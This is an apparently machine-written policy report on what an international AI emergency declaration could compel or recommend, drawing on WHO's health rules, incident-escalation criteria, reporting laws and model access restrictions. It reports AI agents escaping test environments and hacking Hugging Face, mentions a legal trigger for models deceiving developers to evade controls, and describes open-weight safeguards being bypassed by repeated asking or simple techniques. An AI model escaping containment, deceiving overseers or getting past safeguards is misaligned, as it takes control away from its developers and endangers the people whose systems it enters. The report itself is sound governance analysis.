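# What an international AI emergency declaration could compel or recommend

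## What would an international AI emergency declaration be?

An international AI emergency declaration would be a formal finding, by a body acting for many states, that a danger linked to artificial intelligence calls for a coordinated response. As of December 2026, no international body has an express mandate to issue one. Several proposals describe parts of such a system, and some borrow from public health, where the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a global emergency and advise governments on how to respond. Whether an AI declaration would matter much depends on what it could require of governments and the few companies that build the most capable systems.

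The United Nations comes closest to having a suitable body, but it still falls well short. It has two young institutions for AI. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence to work from and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither role includes declaring an emergency. A day earlier, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres had asked member states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The contents he proposed, as listed in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, but no emergency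 power. He wanted states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That he was still asking members to start talks strongly suggests that the UN has no specific mandate to declare an AI emergency. The Security Council might stretch its general powers over threats to the peace to cover an AI danger, but those powers are not a specific mandate.

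Between May and July 2026, AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, during a test started by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The UN panel responded about two months later, on 21 September, with its first thematic brief. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's finding did not require any government or company to act.

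### The finding, the measures and their legal force

A declaration has three parts, and much of the confusion about emergency powers comes from failing to distinguish them. The first is a finding that an emergency exists, made by an authorised person or body after comparing the facts with a definition. The second is the set of measures attached to that finding, such as sharing information, withdrawing a product or stopping an experiment. The third is the legal force of those measures, meaning whether the states or companies they address must carry them out.

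When a national government declares a state of emergency, the declaration typically unlocks powers that officials lack in normal times, and people who disobey face penalties. International declarations rarely work like that. An international body can have clear authority to find that an emergency exists but no authority to give orders about it. A treaty can also impose duties that apply all the time, so that a declaration adds nothing to them. Anyone who expects an international declaration to work like a national one will therefore expect too much from it, and WHO's version is the best illustration.

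### How WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations (IHR) bind nearly every state to rules on reporting and responding to health threats that cross borders. Under Article 12, the WHO Director-General can determine that an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The word "potentially" makes this standard easy to meet, and a great many outbreaks could qualify.

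The Director-General consults the country where the event is happening, which has no veto, and takes advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts who meet in private. The Director-General makes the final decision but nearly always follows the committee's advice. The exception came in July 2022, when the Director-General declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had failed to agree on one. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency".

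The finding comes with temporary recommendations, which may concern screening, vaccination, quarantine or the entry of travellers and goods. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Article 1 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines them as "non-binding advice". They are non-binding because the Director-General has no power to make binding rules. WHO's constitution gives that power, on certain subjects, to the World Health Assembly, in which all member states sit, and each state then has a period in which to reject the regulations the Assembly adopts. States accepted this procedure in advance, but not whatever content one official might write under pressure in an unforeseen crisis.

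Some states wanted to change this after the COVID-19 pandemic. Two proposed amendments would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definitions of temporary recommendations and the longer-lasting standing recommendations, according to the IHR Review Committee's *Proposed amendments in accordance with decision WHA75(9)* (2023). The large package of amendments that the Assembly adopted on 1 June 2024 kept the word, though Phelan and Gostin (2025) rank the package as the most significant reform of the Regulations since their adoption after the SARS outbreak. If governments would not accept binding emergency instructions on disease so soon after a pandemic, they seem unlikely to accept them more readily on AI.

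The rest of the IHR is binding. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may amount to a PHEIC, respond to WHO's requests to verify reports from other sources, and maintain the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks. These duties apply whether or not the Director-General declares a PHEIC, and a declaration adds almost no new obligations.

### What Article 43 asks of a state that goes further

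The IHR also regulate national restrictions that go beyond what the declaring body recommended, which this report calls excess measures. Article 43 permits them if they protect health at least as well as WHO's recommendations. But they may not be more restrictive of international traffic or more intrusive to people than reasonably available alternatives that would give adequate protection.

The state must base its decision on scientific principles, the available scientific evidence of a risk to health, and any specific guidance from WHO. If the scientific evidence is insufficient, the state may rely on other available information, including from WHO and other international bodies.

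If the measure significantly interferes with international traffic, which generally means turning back travellers or goods or holding them for more than 24 hours, the state must also inform WHO within 48 hours of putting it into effect and give WHO its public health rationale and the relevant scientific information. WHO may then ask the state to reconsider. The state must review the measure within three months, and any affected country can request consultations.

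WHO cannot overturn the measure. Somewhat oddly, a government may well break a rule by going further than WHO recommends, although ignoring the recommendation breaks no rule. Governments have often gone further anyway.

### More than one body can claim the power

Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, declared the mpox outbreak a "Public Health Emergency of Continental Security" on 13 August 2024, and WHO declared it a PHEIC the next day. Africa CDC's statute allows it to declare a continental emergency of this kind in close consultation with the affected member states, but does not define the term. The experts advising the agency therefore had to work out their own definition and criteria, in nine areas, during the outbreak. The European Union had given itself a comparable power in 2022.

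Africa CDC's move may have led WHO to act sooner, and by September the two organisations were working from a joint plan. This worked out reasonably well partly because both bodies were dealing with the same disease and broadly wanted the same response. There is less reason to expect a good outcome with AI, because no body holds the mandate to declare an emergency. A UN organ, a regional union or a group of like-minded states could each announce an "AI emergency" using its own definition, and a government that disliked one announcement could object that the other bodies had not made one.

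### What the measures would act on

Measures in an AI emergency would apply to AI models and the machines that run them, whereas health measures apply to travellers, cargo and medical supplies.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, using large amounts of data until the model performs well. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially improves one. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, measured in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

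Deployment means making a trained model available for use, either to a company's own staff or to outside customers. As long as customers reach the model through its maker's servers, the maker can switch it off. An open-weight model is one whose maker has published the parameters, so anyone can download and run it, and the maker cannot withdraw those copies.

### Proposals for an AI version

The most drastic list of measures comes from *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), produced by the AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-lead the programme. An appendix proposes rapid multinational protocols for extreme risks and gives three examples: suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of models and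 freezing financial flows. The main text adds limits on the spread of technology. The paper lists WHO's IHR Emergency Committee as relevant international experience.

The comparison with the IHR Emergency Committee is fair for speed but not for power, because the committee only advises a Director-General whose own recommendations are also only advice. It has no power to suspend experiments or freeze accounts, and freezing money looks much more like economic sanctions than like anything in the IHR. The programme's members seem aware that the legal force would have to come from elsewhere. They envisage a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, and they expect international conventions to create obligations for states gradually. They also concede that the world currently lacks any mechanism that could quickly halt dangerous research or block a malicious deployment. The framework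 leaves open who would determine that an emergency exists, how severe it would have to be, and whether a halt would be addressed to governments or directly to companies.

In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore (NUS), imagines a different kind of emergency, a morning when the internet flickers, card payments fail and ambulances drive to the wrong addresses. The article probably first ran in TIME, since *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from NUS's Centre for International Law, describes a later piece as his second op-ed there. The measures he proposes are mostly meant to keep society running. AllMind's digest of the article, also titled *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, lists definitions and escalation triggers agreed in advance, a global coordinator anchored in the UN, compatible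 systems for reporting incidents, authenticated public communications and plans to keep domestic services going. A separate retelling, Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency*, adds that emergency powers should be lawful, proportionate and open to review, and that no new super-agency is needed.

Most of the measures Truby proposes would be useful even if nobody could compel them, because a government under attack has its own reasons to share information and keep payments working. Legal force matters far more for a halt of the kind on the World Internet Conference's list, because a company that is ahead of its rivals loses something by stopping, and so does the country it is based in.

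A third approach would do without a single declaration. Chatham House, the London think tank, favours protocols that existing organisations could activate within their own fields without waiting for states to agree. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border incidents. This approach is probably the quickest of the three to set up. But an incident that affected banks, hospitals and power grids on the same day would trigger several partial responses, and somebody would still have to decide that they concerned the same incident.

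Some national groundwork already exists. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities are extending the country's general emergency system to risks from advanced AI. The system has four phases (prevention, warning, response and recovery), but concrete mechanisms for the first two were still being developed when the paper appeared. Such a system would make it easier for a country to act on an international recommendation, but it would not answer the question raised in *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum: "who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency?"

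### Which incidents would qualify

Whoever decides will need a test. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked for fast and accurate ways to classify them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The most detailed attempt so far comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They drew on rules from health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety to build a flowchart of eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

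1. AI causation: was AI a causal factor?
2. Scope: does some existing exclusion apply, for instance for military uses?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did somebody extract a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one cluster.
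5. Harm: has harm of a recognised type occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Spread: does containment require international coordination?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that affects other systems or countries?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident requires international coordination. It applies if the incident meets the third criterion, or if it involves severe harm that spreads across borders. "Alert" means other countries should receive information or support. "Discard" means no international response is necessary.

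The third criterion is the boldest because it can be met before anyone is hurt. It copies the IHR, under which a single case of smallpox triggers a report to WHO. Most existing AI laws set a later trigger. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. By then, an emergency declaration would be too late. The Hugging Face hack, which happened after the study's April 2026 cut-off, seems to meet the criterion as a loss of developer control, regardless of the damage it did.

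Gomez and colleagues then ran ten incidents through the flowchart. Five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage by a state-sponsored group using Anthropic's Claude Code | Escalate | Met the immediate-escalation criterion |
| Non-consensual sexualised images from the chatbot Grok, about 6,700 an hour at peak | Escalate | Severe as a cluster |
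| Exposed database at Moltbook, an agent platform | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Severe as a cluster |
| Coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Below the thresholds for escalation |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause of the harm |
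| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Disinformation planted in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The three discarded cases show which kinds of incident the test misses. It excludes events in which AI's role is only suspected, which is awkward because, as Truby observes, the first signs of an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage. It also excludes military uses wherever existing law excludes them. And it covers only harm that AI caused, so it doesn't apply to a company that sees a danger in its own records and stays silent.

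Slow harms are harder to assess. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm has no start date and exists in every country at once, so it always meets the criteria on cross-border spread. An assessor must either declare a permanent emergency or ignore the problem. The two clustered cases in the table avoided this only because they were assessed somewhat generously, since neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm on the published scale. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses, but nobody has yet agreed on the categories or collected the baseline data.

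Emergency declarations can cover chronic problems. WHO has classified polio as a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) for more than a decade.

The results cannot show how well the test would perform in general, because its designers sorted the incidents themselves and there were only ten. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. Escalation is also a much lower bar than a declaration. Half of the incidents qualified for escalation, whereas WHO declared only eight PHEICs between 2009 and 2024. If a declaring body treated every escalated incident as an emergency, governments would soon ignore it, so it would need a further threshold, which no one has drafted.

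An international body would also need to hear about the incidents. Gomez and colleagues found that, for most types of incident, the early signs are visible almost only to the developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them. The Russian influence campaign was an exception because intelligence services, journalists and independent auditors brought it to light. The theft of model weights leaves no such public trail, so the body could apply the third criterion only if someone at the company reported the theft to it.

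## What information could governments and companies be made to share?

Information sharing has the most legal precedent of any measure that an AI emergency declaration might include. Governments have accepted binding duties to warn each other about disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents, and the European Union and California already have reporting rules for AI developers. But the AI rules only require companies to report to their own regulators. No treaty requires a government that learns of an AI danger to tell other governments, so a body that declared an AI emergency today could only ask for information.

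### What an emergency body would need to know

Six questions would come up in almost any AI emergency, and different people hold the answers.

- What happened? The developer has logs of what its model did. The owner of any system the model broke into has records of the damage.
- Which model was it, and which version? Often only the developer knows, and outsiders may be unaware that an unreleased model exists at all.
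- What can the model do? The developer has the fullest test results. Outside evaluators and a few government agencies have some of their own.
- Where is it running? For a closed model, the developer and its cloud providers can answer. For an open-weight model, nobody has a complete list.
- Who else is exposed? Security firms, national cyber agencies and other users of the same software each know part of the answer.
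- What fixes exist? The developer may have one, or the people who maintain the affected software.

These pieces of information can be hard to connect. Gomez and colleagues describe cases in which a developer sees the dangerous event, such as a model helping somebody with a biological weapon, but cannot see any harm that follows because it happens outside the developer's systems. The police might later find the weapon without knowing that a model had helped. An international body would be most useful when evidence of the event and evidence of the harm are in different countries.

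The information would have to travel in two steps. An AI developer would report to its government, which would then report to the international body. In public health, a hospital or laboratory similarly reports to its own government, which then reports to WHO.

### The duties that already exist

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to warn, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), any country that a release of radioactive material may affect. Governments adopted it in response to the Chernobyl disaster five months earlier. The Soviet Union had said nothing in public about the explosion for two days, by which time workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation.

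The AI rules are much newer. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A separate EU Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's binding obligations (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026.

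| Duty, and who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations (states) | Event that may amount to a PHEIC | 24 hours after the state's assessment | WHO |
| 1986 nuclear convention (states) | Accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | Immediately | States that may feel the effects, and the IAEA |
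| EU AI Act, Article 73 (companies) | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
| EU Code of Practice (companies) | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; up to 15 for other harms | EU AI Office |
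| California's SB 53 (companies) | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, whichever authority is appropriate |

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, adds a 72-hour deadline for reports to state authorities.

Every AI report goes to an authority inside the EU or a US state. EU countries must pass serious incidents on to the European Commission, and California may pass its reports to the federal government. Neither the EU nor California has to warn foreign countries. If the United States joined an AI notification treaty, the federal government might have to rely on California and New York for the reports it had promised to other countries, because it has no comprehensive federal AI law.

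The nuclear convention applies once a release is likely, but most of the AI duties, such as SB 53's rule on stolen weights, apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues found only two exceptions: a partial one in the AI Act for violations of fundamental rights, and one in SB 53 for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

A better approach would be a short first notice within a day or so, with the details to follow. Article 73 already lets a company file an incomplete report and finish it later. The first notice only needs to give the type of incident, the type of AI model and what other countries should do to protect themselves.

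Any such arrangement would have to include China, where a standards committee updated emergency guidelines for generative AI in September 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort security incidents, such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. The categories don't match those in the EU or California, so the same event could be urgent in one place and routine in another. Agreeing on a common form for reporting incidents would probably matter more than another statement of principle.

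Under the international health rules, WHO generally may not pass a state's notification on to all other states until certain conditions hold, one of which is that the Director-General has declared a PHEIC. Governments can therefore report early without immediately informing every other state. An AI treaty could likewise let governments report in confidence, with a declaration releasing the information to every member. This is one of the few ways a declaration could change what the law allows, even if everything else attached to it were only advice.

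Neither of the older treaties fines a state that fails to report. Neighbouring countries can detect a nuclear accident by measuring radiation, but a rogue AI agent or a stolen model may leave nothing for them to measure. An AI body would therefore need WHO's power to collect reports from other sources and ask a government to confirm them.

### The AI agents that left their test environments

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The best-known case is the Hugging Face hack, which ran from May to July. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) reports that by 29 July the news was public and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition asking the US government to help slow the industry down. The UN panel's brief and the European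 Commission's reported questions to both companies came later.

Other countries had no right to an early warning, even though people all over the world download models from Hugging Face. A government whose hospitals or ministries used those models would have wanted to know quickly whether the intruder had altered any files.

California's SB 53 probably would not have forced an early report. Under that law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, which a break-in at a software platform would not normally do. The law's deception trigger might have applied if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls, but that would depend on details of the test. The EU Code fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days, though a company could still argue that a test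 inside its own laboratory falls outside the rules.

A treaty could ask governments to collect reports from both AI developers and the organisations that their agents break into. A developer may not notice for some time that an agent has left its test environment, while the affected organisation sees an intrusion but may not know that an AI system is responsible. A reporting duty that falls only on developers would miss the evidence these organisations hold.

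### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies began private talks with the US government in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing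 power. The administration asked them to pause the work, which stayed secret for months.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

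The public had heard a day earlier, in a rather confusing way. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But on the same day the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which can withstand quantum computers. Anthropic had also just published an unrelated theoretical attack on some of that newer encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it was not clear at first which discovery the agencies meant.

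According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and the price of bitcoin plunged. The joint statement of 5 December was partly meant to calm people. The two companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

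None of the duties in the table clearly required the companies to tell anyone what their researchers had learned about their models' capabilities, because those duties apply to incidents and none had occurred. Perhaps the most important AI warning of the year therefore depended on the companies' willingness to give it and on the US government's choice of whom to tell next. An emergency treaty would need to cover dangerous discoveries as well as accidents.

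The system worked fairly well for those inside it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Britain kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Australian agencies joined the American and British calls for a faster move. But because disclosure was left to friendships between intelligence agencies, a government without a private briefing had little way of judging whether 2027 or 2030 was the sensible date.

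### The limits of safe sharing

Sharing the methods would help attackers, but in this case the companies and agencies could share the fix without them. The post-quantum standards were already public, they rest on different mathematics, and using them reveals nothing about how to attack the older systems. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has this protection, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything.

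Information about other emergencies will be harder to share safely. When a software company publishes a patch, attackers often compare the new code with the old to find the hole. A warning can suggest a weakness even if it contains no technical detail. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use. It did not say that anyone had weakened them, but readers could infer that someone had. In such cases the body might have to first warn the organisations that can install the fix, then everybody else a few days later.

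Secrecy also works only for a limited time. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, withholding a method gives defenders more time, but that time is wasted if most of the world's defenders don't know they need to hurry.

An international body that held the companies' technical details would be a tempting target. US intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work on encryption, and the companies may not be able to prevent that. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. A UN office that held the same files, with staff from many countries, would hardly be safer. The best answer is for the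 body to record who has the technical details and what protection they recommend, and leave the details where they are.

Trade secrets are an easier problem than they look, because an emergency body would rarely need a model's weights or training methods, which a company would fiercely resist handing over. It would need to know how the model behaved, how to recognise its activity and how to stop it. More sensitive information is usually shared in tiers, with a warning for the public, a fuller account for governments and the evidence itself for a small group of specialists. Anthropic did something similar when it showed the results of its theoretical attack on the newer encryption to a group of outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. But governments also have AI companies to promote, and an official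 who reads a rival's report may be tempted to pass it on, so rules on who may see what would need to carry penalties.

Governments would be harder to persuade to share intelligence. A government may know about an AI danger only through a spy or an intercept, and it will not risk either to meet a reporting requirement. The nuclear convention avoided a similar problem by making notice of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. An AI treaty would probably need a comparable exception, and governments would surely use it often. They can at least share a conclusion without the source, as Whitehouse did when he called the discovery valid but gave no details. That may be enough for countries that trust Britain, but it would not satisfy China and Russia, so a few technical experts whom all sides accept would need to check the evidence.

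The United States may be moving in the opposite direction. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), which retells a Reuters report, says the NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant code-breaking findings and require security clearances for researchers who do sensitive code-breaking work. There are good security reasons for this, but if the government then classified a finding, the company could not share it with an international body without permission. VandeHei adds that the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The US government therefore probably holds much of the information an international body would most want.

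Companies also worry that a report will be used against them in court. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. International aviation rules go further and require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, as Gomez and colleagues note. People are more candid about mistakes when the purpose of an investigation is to prevent further ones.

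No-blame reporting can protect a company from punishment for making a report, but it can't reasonably excuse whatever the company did beforehand. A regulator who reads about a dangerous test will want to ask questions, so companies that report incidents may get more attention than those that stay quiet. The remedy is to penalize companies heavily for concealing an incident, and lightly or not at all for an honest mistake they report within the deadline.

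## Could a declaration restrict AI systems already in use?

A declaration could recommend restrictions on AI systems already in use. The developers of most leading models could carry them out within hours because these models are closed, meaning they run only on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. The restrictions would not work on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Only a public authority with power over the developer could make the restrictions compulsory. The European Commission, for example, can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the EU.

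### From extra monitoring to full withdrawal

Restrictions on a closed model form a rough ladder from mild to severe. The speeds below are estimates for a developer that cooperates.

| Restriction | Who carries it out | Speed | How an outsider could check | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | Developer | Hours to days | Audit the developer's logs and staffing | Less privacy |
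| Rate limits | Developer and cloud resellers | Hours | Send many requests from test accounts | Slower work, mainly for heavy users |
| Switching off one capability | Developer | Hours for a filter, weeks for retraining | Ask the model for the forbidden help | Some legitimate requests fail |
| Vetted users only | Developer | Hours to cut people off, weeks to vet the rest | Try to sign up; audit the list of users | Everyone off the list loses the model |
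| Blocking by country | Developer and cloud resellers | Hours to days | Try to connect from that country | Whole countries lose the model |
| Return to an earlier version | Developer | Hours, if the old version is ready to run | Run test questions that the two versions answer differently | Weaker results; some software breaks |
| Full withdrawal | Developer and every cloud reseller | Hours | See whether requests fail | Everyone loses the model |

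Monitoring is the mildest of these measures and the hardest to verify. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one version, in which customers of the company's Mythos models must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A foreign government can't tell from the outside whether anybody looks at that data, but anyone with an account would notice a full withdrawal. Governments that distrust each other may therefore prefer withdrawal, even though it is harsher, because they can verify it.

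Switching off one capability is often the best trade-off. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations and Fable 5.2 for the public, and Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, so the safeguards seem to hinder most scientists very little. But a filter only covers dangers that somebody foresaw, and it works poorly against a model that misbehaves without being asked to.

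Blocking a country's access to a model is quick, but a determined user can get around the block by connecting through another country. Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault. Any order to withdraw a model must also cover the companies that resell it. For example, customers could get Mythos Preview, the first model in the Mythos series, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic.

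### The vetted release of Mythos Preview

The best example of restricted access so far was voluntary. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

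The partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. According to *Project Glasswing*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's safety documentation for the model, automated classifiers checked for misuse but did not block these trusted users.

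Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long and wanted defenders to have a head start. Anthropic also lacked safeguards good enough to block the model's most dangerous outputs and planned to develop them on a less risky model first.

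Access then widened in stages. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations from more than fifteen countries would join. In October the company moved to three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply. Moving from a hand-picked list to a broader application system took about six months, which suggests that an emergency body could not expect good vetting in a week.

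Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before release, when no hospital or software company depended on it. An emergency body might have to act after a model is already in use, and taking it away from millions of users would be much harder.

The company also decided who got to defend themselves first. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer also known as Zhipu, objected to this approach when it launched a rival model, arguing that smaller security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too. The argument serves Z.ai's interests, but it is fair. A declaration could improve on the company's voluntary approach by recommending criteria for access, so that a power company in a country without close ties to Silicon Valley had some chance of getting it.

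### Why the ladder fails for open-weight models

Almost none of these restrictions work once a developer has published a model's weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filters and bans on particular users all require control over access to the model. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training. Sometimes they don't need to, and AISI got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, by asking a few more times.

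Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the most worrying case to date. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution, but the loss of control after a model is published doesn't depend on that comparison.

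The last good opportunity to restrict an open-weight model comes just before its weights are published. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tried the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published them under the MIT licence, which allows anybody to copy and modify them. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, began serving Kimi K3.1 Pro from its own servers on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). For those twelve days, Moonshot could have applied every restriction in the table. A declaration made during such an interval could ask the developer to delay publication, and users would lose little because they could keep using the hosted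 version.

After a model is published, governments can still ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face to remove its files. This would deter casual users. But people who already have a copy can pass it on, and a site in another country can host it.

Cloud providers are a better target, because the biggest open models need far more memory than an ordinary home computer has. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, so most people who want to run it must rent machines. Cloud providers could refuse to offer the model and could check the identity of customers who rent large servers. Neither step would stop a government or a criminal group with its own chips. The benefit would also fade, because models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less, according to a 2025 finding included in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

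Patching vulnerable software is the most dependable response to a cyber danger because it works no matter who has the model, though attackers can study a published fix before users install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Once a victim loaded a web page, the attacker could read files on the victim's computer. An emergency body could usefully ask software makers to send fixes to users sooner after publishing them, or to keep fixes private until they ship.

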